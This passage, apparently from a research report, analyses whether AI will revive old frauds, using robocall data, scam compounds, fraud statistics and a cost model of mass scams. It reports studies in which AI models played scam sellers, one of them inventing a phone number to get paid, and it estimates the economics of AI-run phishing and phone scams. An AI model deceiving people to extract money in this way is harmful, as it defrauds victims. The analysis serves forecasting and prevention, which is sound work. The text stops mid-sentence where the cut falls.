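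Telephone researchers can also measure unsolicited calls by setting up lines that nobody uses and recording who calls. For *Who's Calling?* (2020), Prasad and colleagues monitored up to 66,606 such lines over eleven months. Since no real person owned the numbers, nearly every call was unsolicited. The lines received about 1.5 million calls, or roughly two a month each. The researchers answered some of the calls automatically and grouped the recordings into campaigns. They found no evidence that answering calls led to more of them, contrary to common advice, and most campaigns rarely used the same number twice.

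That study describes the network before caller authentication became compulsory, so its findings are now historical. Its method doesn't depend on people filing complaints, but unused lines get fewer calls than numbers on marketing lists. In a 2023 follow-up, Prasad and colleagues sorted the transcripts of 232,723 robocalls by subject, which is more useful for forecasting fraud because it can separate scams from appointment reminders.

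### What the countermeasures achieved

The National Do Not Call Registry, a list of phone numbers whose owners do not want sales calls, opened in June 2003. Americans added more than 10 million numbers in its first four days, and it held 258.5 million by September 2025. Swindlers ignore the list, so it was never likely to stop fraud. It may have made fraud easier to notice, though, because honest companies don't call listed numbers and an unexpected sales call to one is now suspicious in itself.

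Enforcement after the event has been weak. The FTC has sued 570 companies and 449 individuals since 2003 and collected nearly $400 million. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, can impose fines but must ask the Justice Department to collect them. The Congressional Research Service found that the FCC referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023 and the department actively pursued two.

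A 2019 law, the TRACED Act, led to the main technical remedy, a pair of standards with the joint name STIR/SHAKEN. They let the telephone company at one end of a call vouch for the caller's number to the company at the other end:

1. The caller's company attaches a digital signature to the call, with one of three levels of trust. Full attestation, or level A, means that the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Partial attestation, or level B, means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number. Gateway attestation is for calls that it cannot verify, such as those arriving from another network.
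2. The signature travels with the call, provided that every network on the way uses internet technology. Older equipment strips it out.
3. The recipient's company checks the signature and uses the trust level, along with its own analysis of calling patterns, to decide whether to put the call through, label it "spam likely" or block it.

The signature carries no information about what the caller will say, so a swindler who has properly obtained a number can get the highest level of trust for a fraudulent call.

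Large carriers had to adopt the system by June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, the large carriers had passed 95% implementation by early 2026, but only about 45% of calls carried a full signature. Smaller carriers still have much older equipment.

There is some evidence that the system worked at first. The Congressional Research Service credits it with a fall of about 11% in high-volume illegal robocalls with faked numbers between 2021 and 2022. FTC complaints dropped by 46% in the 2022 fiscal year, the first full year after the deadline for large companies. But complaints had been falling since 2017, before any such system was compulsory, and YouMail's totals stayed about level. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the effect on the overall number of calls is hard to pinpoint, which seems right. The system probably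 made faked numbers less useful without making robocalls much rarer.

Robocallers also adapted. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, by TransNexus, which sells authentication software, found that 88.1% of calls signed by the ten most prolific signers of robocalls had level A, the highest trust rating. That month the FCC (2025) said robocallers were getting round the protections through internet-telephony companies with direct access to phone numbers, and it tightened the rules for such companies. In August 2025 it had already cut more than 1,200 non-compliant companies off the American network. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the FCC voted in November 2026 to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to American numbers.

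Some of the traffic moved to text messages, which the signatures do not cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. By 2025 they were the most common way for impostors to make contact, and Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostor scams that year. A forecaster who tracked only voice calls would see a remedy beginning to work and miss the fraud that had moved to texts.

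The robocall's timing fits the crime harvest, the pattern in which crime follows a careless innovation and a remedy comes later. Complaints had reached 63,000 a month by 2009, and the signatures became compulsory in 2021, so the remedy took at least twelve years. Robocall scams have continued since then. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), a radio station's report from October, reports that unwanted calls are declining but scammers still find ways to make money.

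### Scam compounds

Meanwhile the long confidence game returned, in a form that its operators call "pig butchering". A stranger gets in touch through a dating app, or with a text apparently meant for someone else, and spends weeks being friendly or romantic. Eventually the stranger mentions making money in cryptocurrency. The victim puts money into a trading site that the swindlers control, sees the balance grow and may be able to withdraw a small profit. Once the victim has sent all the money they can raise, the site blocks withdrawals, and the swindlers often demand a "tax" to release the money.

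Maurer's confidence men would have recognised nearly all of this. They called the early profit "the convincer", and the trading site serves the same purpose as their fake betting room. The tax at the end is an advance-fee fraud. The largest difference is that victims now usually think the investment is legal, so they have less reason to keep quiet, although many are too embarrassed to report it.

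Much of this fraud comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In *Online Scam Operations and Trafficking into Forced Criminality in Southeast Asia* (2023), the UN human rights office cited estimates that criminals may be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. These estimates are rough because researchers cannot survey the compounds. Many of the victims had answered advertisements for jobs that did not exist. The office linked the growth of these operations to the pandemic, which closed casinos, pushed their operators towards online business, and left migrants stranded without work.

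Investment fraud losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center grew from $1.45 billion in 2021 to $6.57 billion in 2024, while the number of robocalls stayed roughly level. These figures include frauds unrelated to the compounds, and more victims may have learned where to complain, but a more than fourfold rise in three years is hard to explain by increased reporting alone.

Governments have raided compounds, freed workers and pursued the owners. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity and fuel to several towns across its border with Myanmar, and more than 7,000 people came out of compounds there. That October American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate, and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin. But the operators can relocate, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime warned in April 2025 that they were spreading to Africa and South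 America.

The compounds used smartphones, messaging apps and cryptocurrency to befriend people on other continents and receive their savings, but they grew mainly by adding workers. A recorded message can open a conversation, but until recently no machine could keep up a convincing one with a lonely person for weeks. Workers in the compounds did this in shifts, and coercion made their labour cheap.

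A crime's bottleneck is the step that limits how far it can grow. For telephone salesrooms it was probably the cost of having a person make every call. Robocalls removed that cost, but a person usually still had to persuade anyone who responded, and a message sent to millions of strangers has to be short and crude. In the long confidence game, contacting people is easy and persuading them takes much more work. A forecaster should therefore record which step a technology made easier and who still did the others. Someone who knew only the robocall record would expect automation to bring more attempts, most of them poor, followed by filters. The scam compounds suggest that far fewer attempts can take more money if each one gets enough attention.

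This matters for AI because a language model can hold a long conversation. If conversation was the bottleneck, the long confidence game should grow without a matching increase in workers and appear in places without a supply of coerced labour. The forecast could fail even if the technology works, because gangs that pay their workers little or nothing have less reason to replace them and still have to move the money. Even rough headcounts at compounds are therefore worth collecting alongside losses.

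## Checking that the crime really came back

The complaints about robocalls could mislead a forecaster into seeing a fall that never happened. It is easier to mistakenly see a rise, because someone collecting revived crimes is looking for figures that go up. Reported fraud can rise because swindlers commit more of it, because victims report more of it, or because the police and other agencies record more of what victims tell them. Only an increase in the fraud committed belongs in the growth field.

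### What a reported loss is made of

For any kind of fraud in any year:

**reported loss = incidents × share reported × average loss**

Incidents are all the frauds that took place, the share reported is the fraction of them that the agency counted, and the average loss covers only those counted cases. The number of reports is incidents times the share reported.

In this invented example, a country has 100,000 frauds a year. Victims report one in ten, with an average loss of £1,000, so the agency that collects the reports counts 10,000 frauds and £10 million in losses. The next year it opens a simple reporting website and advertises it on television. The table compares how the agency's totals might change that year for different reasons.

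| Case | Incidents | Share reported | Reports | Average reported loss | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | £1,000 | £10m |
| All victims report more often | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 | £1,000 | £20m |
| Fraud doubles, reporting stays the same | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 | £1,000 | £20m |
| Victims of small frauds start to report | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 | £600 | £12m |

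Reports double in every later row, but fraud grows in only one of them. The agency could not tell from its own figures whether fraud or the rate of reporting had doubled.

The last row probably shows the most common way that reporting rises, since people who lost a lot are already more likely to report. *The Dark Figure of Online Property Crime* (Tcherni-Buzzeo, Davis and colleagues, 2016) concludes from earlier research that official figures over-represent crimes with large losses. A forecaster should check whether the average reported loss falls as reports rise.

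Business email compromise is a good example. A swindler poses as a company's boss or supplier and gets someone to send a payment to the wrong account. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a set of slides, gives the number of complaints and the losses that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published. Dividing the losses by the number of complaints gives the average loss per complaint.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
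|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,417 | $226m | $93,500 |
| 2015 | 7,837 | $246m | $31,400 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | $361m | $30,100 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | $676m | $43,100 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1,298m | $63,700 |

In 2015 complaints more than tripled, but losses rose by only 9%. That is consistent with smaller victims learning where to complain, though swindlers may also have turned to smaller firms. From 2015 to 2018 complaints rose 2.6 times and the average loss doubled. Better reporting would not normally raise the average loss, so the growth after 2015 is much stronger evidence that the fraud itself increased.

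The formula also shows how much reporting would have to change to explain a rise on its own. Investment fraud losses reported to the FBI grew about 4.5 times between 2021 and 2024. If 10% of victims complained in 2021 and the average loss stayed the same, 45% would have had to complain in 2024, which is hard to believe. If 2% complained in 2021, the share would have had to reach just 9%. Nobody knows the starting share, so the case for real growth is good but not conclusive. The FBI's figures for AI-related losses are even less certain, because victims may not be able to tell whether AI was involved.

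### What each source counts

Police records depend most on whether victims report the crime. *The Dark Figure and the Cyber Fraud Rise in Europe* (Kemp, Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) compared police figures with bank data and with victim surveys, which ask a sample of people about crimes they suffered, reported or not. In five countries or regions, 19% to 26% of the fraud victims surveyed had gone to the police, compared with 38% to 58% of victims of other property crimes. In Catalonia and Germany, people who had not reported a fraud mostly said it was too minor, reporting was too much trouble, or the police could do nothing.

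Changes in how crimes are recorded can also distort the trend. England and Wales replaced their fraud reporting service, Action Fraud, with Report Fraud in December 2025. In October 2026, the Office for National Statistics published figures for the year to June 2026, which includes the changeover. Frauds that people reported directly rose by 15% to 348,944. Cifas, an industry body that shares information about fraud, referred 8% more cases. UK Finance, which represents banks, referred about a million reports, a rise of 79%, mainly because the police had worked more closely with its members. The victim survey for England and Wales, which none of this affects, put the rise in fraud at 11%, so the bank referrals alone would have overstated the growth about sevenfold.

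The statistics regulator removed the recorded fraud figures' accreditation in 2014. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* found in 2025 that they currently had "no credible way" to regain it. The figures are still useful, partly because they include frauds against businesses, which the household survey leaves out.

Complaint portals have the same weakness as police records and are open to more people. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints from anyone who fills in an online form. The FTC's Consumer Sentinel pools the agency's own complaints with those passed on by other agencies and organisations, so its total can jump when a new contributor joins. Neither verifies most of the complaints or the losses reported in them. But both provide yearly figures for narrow categories, such as romance or investment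 fraud, that few surveys are large enough to measure. The portals are better for spotting which types of fraud are changing than for measuring how much fraud there is.

Banks see frauds that nobody reports to the police. Kemp and colleagues found that Spanish banks detected 888,000 fraudulent card transactions in 2016, while the police recorded 35,824 card frauds, or 4% as many. These figures may overstate the gap, because a thief can use one stolen card several times and the police may record that as one offence. But even if each case involved five transactions, the police would have recorded only about a fifth of the cases.

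Bank data are weakest on the oldest frauds. The Spanish figures cover only payments that the account holder did not authorise. Victims of advance-fee and romance frauds send the money themselves, so the payment may look like an ordinary transfer to the bank. A forecaster could learn a lot about stolen cards from such data, but almost nothing about modern versions of the Spanish Prisoner fraud.

Victim surveys avoid most of these problems, as long as the questions stay the same from year to year. But they usually leave out businesses, and the survey in England and Wales also leaves out people in care homes, student halls and prisons. Some victims never find out they were defrauded, and others may be too embarrassed to tell an interviewer.

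Surveys also measure the number of incidents better than the amount of money lost. In a March 2026 bulletin on fraud, ONS reported that 70% of the incidents that cost the victim money in the survey for the year to March 2025 involved less than £250, and 1% involved £10,000 or more. The total depends heavily on that 1%, which is a handful of people in any sample, so one or two unusual answers can change it a lot. This may partly explain why survey estimates of losses differ so much. Clayton lists an Australian survey that suggests losses of hundreds of dollars per person per year and a six-country European survey that found about €10.

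### When the survey began counting fraud

The Crime Survey for England and Wales has run since 1981, but for more than thirty years its main estimate left out fraud and computer misuse (hacking and viruses). When statisticians added these offences, the first full-year estimate for them was 5.8 million. The Week's *One in ten Britons falls victim to online crime* described this as the true extent of cybercrime, but the figure covered all kinds of fraud.

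ONS treats the year to March 2017 as the first that can be compared with later ones. It estimated 11.2 million crimes for that year, including 3.4 million frauds and 1.8 million computer misuse offences. Without those two categories, the total would have been about 6 million. The new questions therefore nearly doubled measured crime by counting offences that the old total had missed, not because there were more victims.

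| Survey estimate | Year to March 2017 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3.4 million | 4.5 million | +34% |
| Computer misuse | 1.8 million | 817,000 | −54% |
| All other crime in the main estimate | about 6.0 million | about 4.4 million | about −27% |
| Total | 11.2 million | 9.7 million | −14% |

Fraud and computer misuse together barely changed, from 5.2 million to 5.3 million. But fraud, the old offence, grew by a third, while computer misuse, which cannot exist without computers, fell by half. This is the pattern Grabosky would have expected, at least for households.

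The fraud estimate was still 3.2 million in the year to March 2024, slightly below its 2017 level, and then jumped to 4.2 million in a single year. Generative AI was spreading at the time, but it may not explain the jump. Bank and credit account fraud made up more than half of the increase, and in nine out of ten of those cases the offender and the victim had no contact. A language model that writes persuasive messages would not obviously help with them.

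Bank and credit account fraud was about as common in the year to March 2025 as in 2017. Over the same period, consumer fraud, advance-fee fraud and other kinds, such as investment fraud, together rose 88%, from 910,000 incidents to 1.7 million. These kinds are closer to the old swindles, but about two thirds of the incidents were consumer and retail fraud, a broad category that includes both phone scams and goods that never arrive.

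The survey's results lag behind events, so they are a delayed guide to how AI is affecting crime this year. Interviews for the latest estimate ran from July 2025 to June 2026 and covered the twelve months before each interview, so the crimes could date from as early as July 2024.

### Did crime move online?

Even a well-measured rise in online fraud can have three explanations. Suppose swindlers used to defraud 100 people a year by post and now defraud 80 by email. If they still defraud 100 by post, total fraud has grown. If they now defraud only 20 by post, most fraud has moved to email and the total is unchanged. If they still defraud 100 by post but the emails come from former burglars, fraud has grown by displacing burglary, and crime as a whole may not have risen.

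In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues noted that the British government was about to move all welfare claims online. Benefit fraud would then become a computer crime, although the lie and the payment would be the same as on paper. It would count as a revived crime only if the website brought more false claims or new kinds of claimant.

Displacement is more disputed because of what criminologists call the crime drop, the fall in recorded burglary, car theft and many other offences in most rich countries since the early 1990s. Tcherni-Buzzeo and colleagues pointed out that the American figures behind this finding count burglary, theft, vehicle theft and some arson, but have no category for online property crime. Using several national victim surveys, they argued that property crime might not have fallen as much as people thought.

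In *Crime Drop or Police Recording Flop?* (2019, first published online in 2017), Stefano Caneppele and Marcelo Aebi compared the decline in offline crime with the rise in online crime and "hybrid" crime, which has both online and offline parts. They concluded that this rise had contributed to the fall in offline crime, and that the crime drop was "partially" an illusion.

This combines two claims. The first, about counting, is that police statistics miss much of the crime that has grown. The second, about cause, is that offenders or opportunities moved from the street to the internet. The evidence for the first is much better.

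Farrell and Birks (2018), in *Did cybercrime cause the crime drop?*, rejected the claim that it did. They collected no new data but checked the claim against existing research, starting with dates. Burglary and theft in the United States had been falling since the early 1980s, and property crime in England and Wales peaked in 1992–93. In 1993 only 2% of Americans and 0.5% of British people had used the internet. Offenders more often come from poorer households, which went online later than others.

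They also doubted that one crime could replace the other. A teenager who steals cars for fun has neither the skills nor much reason to take up phishing. Phone theft rose from the mid-1990s, which would be odd if thieves were giving up street crime for online crime. Better security fits the details better. As car crime fell, the stolen cars were older on average, presumably because newer ones were harder to steal. Burglaries by forced entry also fell, while those through unlocked doors and windows did not.

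The ONS survey puts the peak in theft a little later, in 1995, still before most British homes were online. By its estimates, theft fell from 11.6 million incidents that year to 2.7 million in the latest year, a drop of 8.9 million. Even if all 4.5 million frauds were thefts that had moved online, they would explain only about half of that drop.

Farrell and Birks conclude that cybercrime rose independently of the fall in street crime. They seem right about the crime drop, but they were not asking whether fraud grew. They thought some fraudsters could plausibly have gone online, and said that opportunities for cybercrime increased as the internet spread. Their conclusion helps the case that fraud revived, because if few burglars became online swindlers, most of the growth in online fraud is extra crime.

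Kemp and colleagues tested whether fraud had simply moved online, which is the more relevant question for a forecaster. If it had, offline fraud should have fallen by about as much as online fraud rose. In Spain, the rate of fraudulent card transactions rose by more than 50% between 2012 and 2016. Remote fraud, in which nobody presents the card in person, accounted for the whole increase, while face-to-face card fraud fell only slightly. In Catalonia, police-recorded internet fraud rose strongly while other fraud stayed roughly stable. In Sweden, internet fraud doubled between 2010 and 2015 in one series while other fraud fell by 10%.

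The Catalan and Swedish figures may partly reflect changes in how people report fraud and how officers label cases, which is less of a worry with the bank data. All three sources suggest that fraud grew overall and that a little of it moved between media. The best remaining objection is that offline fraud might have risen without the internet, in which case some online fraud replaced offline fraud that would otherwise have happened, but there is no obvious way to measure that.

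### What crime costs

Anderson and colleagues wrote their 2012 study after Britain's Ministry of Defence asked for an independent look at the costs of cybercrime. Few experts believed an earlier government-commissioned report by the defence contractor Detica, which estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, including £21 billion to companies, mainly through stolen secrets and espionage.

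The team counted criminals' earnings, victims' losses, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defence separately. Where they had only British or only global figures for a crime, they scaled them using Britain's share of the world economy, about 5%. They estimated that a typical citizen's direct costs were in the low hundreds of pounds, euros or dollars a year for traditional offences such as tax and welfare fraud, a few pounds for frauds that the internet had transformed, such as card fraud, and tens of pence for wholly new computer crimes.

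*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the 2012 study and found much the same. Tax and welfare fraud still cost each citizen in the low hundreds of euros or dollars, and new computer crimes still cost tens of cents. Payment fraud and similar offences now cost tens of euros or dollars. This looks like a big increase from the "a few" reported in 2012, but Clayton, a co-author of both studies, gives the 2012 result as tens of dollars too. The estimates are so rough that they could fail to show a doubling in cost.

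The 2019 study also found that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, was online. The team had guessed this in 2012, and by 2019 victim surveys in several countries supported it. But the online share can rise because other property crime falls. If a country had 2 million online offences and 6 million thefts, and thefts then fell to 2 million, the online share would rise from a quarter to a half without any increase in online crime. So the finding is good evidence that online crime is a large part of the problem, but it doesn't reliably show how fast online crime grew.

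For forecasting, the more useful finding is that payment fraud more than doubled in value between the two studies but fell slightly as a proportion of all payments. A bank checking whether its defences work should look at the proportion, but someone forecasting the number of victims needs the total, which grew because people made more electronic payments and the share lost to fraud barely changed. Kemp and colleagues found something similar in Spain, where fraud rose only slightly as a percentage of card transactions. This suggests that when a new technology spreads, fraud will grow about as fast as the activity it targets unless prevention improves.

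Clayton reports that worldwide telecoms fraud fell from $40 billion to $29.2 billion as calls became cheaper, since there is less to gain from stealing a cheap service. Fake anti-virus software had almost disappeared, while calls from fake technical support staff were growing very rapidly. A forecaster who followed only the support calls would record a new wave of fraud, though at least some of it may have been the same business using a different script.

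Estimates of global cybercrime damage are still too imprecise to show trends. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. They combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending to estimate damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that a 20% rise in cybercrime due to AI would add about $100 billion in damage, and concluded that such a rise could not be detected directly in the available data.

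### How strong the evidence is

Total fraud against individuals very probably grew in western Europe over the past fifteen years. Kemp and colleagues looked at regular victim surveys in several countries with broadly unchanged questions, and fraud rose between 2010 and 2017 in every survey with more than two years of data. In England and Wales, the victim survey shows a rise of 34% in the nine years since 2017, and of 88% in eight years for the kinds of fraud closest to the old swindles. This growth is much smaller than complaint figures suggest. FBI complaints of business email compromise, for example, rose more than eightfold in four years.

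The share of this growth that technology caused is less certain. The Home Office told Parliament, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament in December 2025, that about half of fraud in England and Wales is cyber-enabled. Computers have roughly doubled fraud if none of those cases would have happened without them, and have added nothing if all of them would have happened some other way. Offline fraud fell only slightly in Spain and Sweden, which suggests that the truth is nearer to doubling. But a doubling over the whole life of the internet is modest compared with the fall in the cost of sending a message.

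The evidence for earlier technologies is far weaker. None of the seven episodes covered so far, from the prisoner letters of the 1900s to the scam compounds, has victim surveys from both before and after the change. Only robocalls and the compounds have figures that one agency collected over several years.

A forecaster should therefore give the base rate twice, once for all the episodes and once for those with comparable figures from before and after. Fraud grew in nearly all seven plausible revivals. Only two have such figures, and fraud grew in both, though the figures depend on people choosing to complain. The rate is high either way, but two cases can support only a very cautious forecast.

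## Working out why a crime came back

Fraud grew in nearly all seven episodes, but not always for a reason that applies to AI. Nigerian letters multiplied mostly because of falling incomes and counterfeit stamps, while robocalls multiplied because calls became cheap. A forecaster who recorded only the dates would treat both as equally good evidence about AI. With so few cases, the forecast depends heavily on which ones had causes that apply to AI.

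If each step of a fraud costs money, the most practical way to find out why the fraud came back is to check which cost fell before it grew. The forecaster can then ask whether AI lowers the same cost.

### A profit model for mass fraud

A swindler contacts many people and some reply. Somebody then spends time on each reply, a few of the people who replied pay, and the swindler has to move their money out of reach of banks and police. Seven quantities describe this:

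- **N** is the number of contacts sent.
- **c** is the cost of sending one contact.
- **r** is the share of contacts that bring a reply.
- **h** is the cost of handling one reply, which is mostly labour.
- **p** is the share of people who reply that end up paying.
- **A** is the average amount each payer sends.
- **k** is the share of that amount the swindler keeps after moving it. The rest goes to launderers, to "money mules" who lend their bank accounts, and to payments that banks freeze.

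Sending costs N × c. The contacts bring N × r replies, which cost h each to handle, and N × r × p payers, who are each worth A × k. So:

**profit = N × (r × p × A × k − r × h − c)**

Answering replies is worthwhile only if p × A × k is greater than h. Sending the messages is worthwhile only if r × (p × A × k − h) is greater than c. The formula leaves out fixed costs and the risk of prison. Fixed costs can be small. One trafficking victim said a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200.

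The costs are easier to compare per payer. To find one payer, the swindler must on average make 1/(r × p) contacts and handle 1/p replies. Each payer therefore costs c/(r × p) in contacts and h/p in replies, and the swindler loses A × (1 − k) in moving the money.

### Letters, emails, robocalls and AI

Legitimate bulk mailers have paid very roughly 25 cents to a dollar to address, print and deliver a letter. Spam-for-hire services around 2008 charged $70 to just over $100 per million emails, or about a hundredth of a cent each. The one-cent figure for robocalls below is a guess, because the Senate Aging Committee (2017) heard only that internet calls cost practically nothing.

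The best figure for the cost of AI replies comes from a simulation in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026). Ten AI models each played both a buyer and a seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents per conversation for both sides. They were short, and those that ended in payment typically took three turns. A fraud that takes weeks of correspondence would need far more text, so the table uses a hundred times that cost, or $1.50.

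The table describes the same advance-fee fraud in each medium. In every column, 5% of the people who reply send money, an average of $3,000 each, and the swindler keeps 80% of it. Those three values and the ones with an asterisk are illustrative. The $40 per reply represents eight hours' work at $5 an hour.

| | Posted letter | Bulk email | Robocall | Bulk email, AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
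| Cost of one contact (c) | $0.50 | $0.0001 | $0.01* | $0.0001 |
| Share who reply (r) | 1 in 100* | 1 in 10,000* | 1 in 1,000* | 1 in 10,000* |
| Cost of one reply (h) | $40* | $40* | $40* | $1.50* |
| Contacts needed per payer | 2,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Sending, per payer | $1,000 | $20 | $200 | $20 |
| Replies, per payer | $800 | $800 | $800 | $30 |
| Moving the money, per payer | $600 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
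| **Profit per payer** | **$600** | **$1,580** | **$1,400** | **$2,350** |

With letters, sending is the largest cost. With email and robocalls it is labour, and with AI replies it is moving the money.

The reply rates are the weakest part of the table. In 2008 a group of computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and redirected some of its pharmacy advertisements to a harmless copy of the shop. Almost 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, or one in 12.5 million. The table uses a rate of one payer per 200,000 emails. At the Storm rate, sending enough emails to get one payer would cost about $1,250, more than it costs by post. People buying pills are not fraud victims, and the researchers warned against using their rate elsewhere. But the comparison does show that cheaper contact helps a swindler only if the reply rate falls proportionally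 less than the price of contact.

The same arithmetic suggests some caution about AI-written phishing, the emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that a model can write an email tailored to one person for 0.2 to 0.4 cents, which is 20 to 40 times the price of bulk spam. At the table's reply rate, a 0.3-cent email would cost $600 per payer instead of $20. To match bulk spam's cost per payer, it would need thirty times as many replies, unless the people who replied were also more likely to pay. Tailoring probably makes more sense for large targets, such as companies, than for the general public.

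AI phone calls are a similar case. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI system that makes fraudulent phone calls and estimated that it would cost an attacker 39 cents a call. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), AI agents succeeded in 36% of attempts at a range of phone scams, at under 75 cents per success. At 39 cents a call, having AI ring every number in the table's robocall column would cost $7,800 per payer, more than each payer would send. The true figure would be lower because most people would hang up quickly. If a recorded message went first and the AI spoke only to the one person in a thousand who responded, the AI calls would cost $7.80 per payer. So AI looks more like a replacement for the salesroom than for the recording.

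### How the bottleneck moves

The table can also help explain growth that had little to do with new technology. For a letter swindler, halving the cost of postage raises the profit per payer from $600 to $1,100. An email swindler who paid nothing for sending would gain only $20 per payer. Counterfeit stamps therefore mattered a great deal to the Nigerian letter trade, and so did low wages, because each payer costs $800 in labour. Nobody has recorded the trade's costs, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

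A gang can be limited by its staff as well as its costs. Suppose ten people each work 2,000 hours a year and spend eight hours on every reply. They can handle 2,500 replies, from which 125 people pay a total of $375,000. Getting those replies takes 25 million emails, which cost $2,500 to send. The gang could easily send ten times as many emails, but it wouldn't have time to answer the extra replies.

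If AI answers instead, the same gang can send 250 million emails for $25,000, handle 25,000 replies for $37,500, and find 1,250 payers, who send $3.75 million. That is ten times as much money to move. If banks close a mule's account after about $30,000, the gang needs 125 accounts a year instead of 13. Each account might also cost more to find, because other gangs would be looking for mules too. If k fell from 80% to 54%, the gang would earn no more per payer than before automation, though it would still have ten times as many payers.

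There is decent evidence that collecting the money is the hard part. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) summarises research that traced spam sales from the email to the bank. Accounts, traffic and servers were cheap and easy to replace, but a handful of banks processed the vast majority of the payments. Those were card payments for goods, and modern swindlers can also take cryptocurrency, which avoids some of the same checks. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) also lists cashing out among the "boring" logistical jobs that stop many online crimes from growing.

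Studies of AI fraud often stop before the step where the criminal collects the money. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that full automation earned more per hour than human work, whether alone or combined with AI. But the study left out the time needed to turn a click into money, and it acknowledged that this probably made its profit estimates too high.

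Scam compounds are a better test, because researchers know something about who does what. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around them. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% found victims and won their trust. The other 13% included launderers, technicians and the senior staff who took over when it was time for victims to invest. Workers also dropped unpromising targets early because building trust takes so long, which suggests that labour was scarce even when coercion made it cheap.

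Replacing all 260 or so junior workers with AI would save the gang money on guards, food and recruitment, but it would not bring in more victims if the remaining 40 people were already busy. Growth would depend on whether the senior staff had time to spare or AI could do their jobs too.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do the junior work. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one of whom was secretly an AI. The participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. The gap is large, but the group was very small, and complying with a request in a study is very different from sending savings to a stranger.

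Cheaper replies should also change who gets defrauded. With human replies, the email swindler in the table needs about $1,025 from the average payer to break even, but with AI replies he needs only $63. Small frauds on poorer victims, such as Squire's $70 delivery fee, could therefore become profitable. If AI is the cause of a revival, the number of victims should then rise faster than total losses. This prediction could fail if mules charge a flat fee for each payment, since that would wipe out the profit on small sums.

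Squire's experiment supports the labour half of this argument better than the rest. Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance. Grok refused every time, and Opus usually agreed to take payment on delivery instead. But a swindler can use whichever model is most willing. In the conversations where the seller did not refuse or warn the buyer, buyers who wanted proof of identity paid 21% of the time, while other buyers paid 87% to 92% of the time. Kimi invented a phone number for buyers who wanted proof in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16.

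However, the buyers were all AI models instructed to want the furniture, and none of them could call the phone number. The study also left out setting up the marketplace and payment accounts. It is good evidence that h can be tiny, but it can't give a realistic value for p.

### Why scam emails are so implausible

If replies take a lot of work to handle, a scammer can make a mistake by attracting too many of them. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why scammers who made up dead relatives and stolen millions didn't also make up a different country. On a website that catalogued scam emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. By then the phrase "Nigerian scam" was so familiar that Google suggested it to anyone who typed "Nigeria".

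Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from the fact that most people who answer a scam email never pay. Let d be the share of people who would pay if the swindler worked on them, whom he calls viable. Let G be the net gain from a viable person and C the cost of working on someone who turns out not to be. If the swindler corresponds with all N people, the expected return is:

**N × (d × G − (1 − d) × C)**

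This is positive when d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C. Adding d × C to both sides gives d × (G + C) > C, so corresponding with everyone pays only if:

**d > C / (G + C)**

If 1% of people are viable, the gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. The condition is the same as the one for replies in the profit model. Substituting p for d, h for C and A × k − h for G gives p > h/(A × k). With the table's numbers, the email swindler needs at least one payer in every 60 replies, or one in 1,600 if AI handles the replies.

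The opening email costs almost nothing, but it determines who replies. A ridiculous story puts off people who would see through the fraud later, after hours of work. Here is an invented comparison, using $2,400 for the money kept from each payer:

| | Replies | Payers | Profit at $40 a reply | Profit at $1.50 a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible email | 1,000 | 10 | −$16,000 | $22,500 |
| Ridiculous email | 100 | 5 | $8,000 | $11,850 |

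When a person writes the replies, the ridiculous email is more profitable even though it loses half the victims. The plausible email becomes more profitable once a reply costs less than about $13. So if Herley is right and AI makes replies almost free, scam emails should become more believable.

Swindlers can also choose whom to pursue once people have replied, by judging how promising each one looks. Lowering the standard brings in more viable people and more time-wasters. Let t be the share of viable people the swindler pursues, and f the share of everyone else. The return is N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C). It is highest at the point where a slightly lower standard would add as much cost as gain, which is where:

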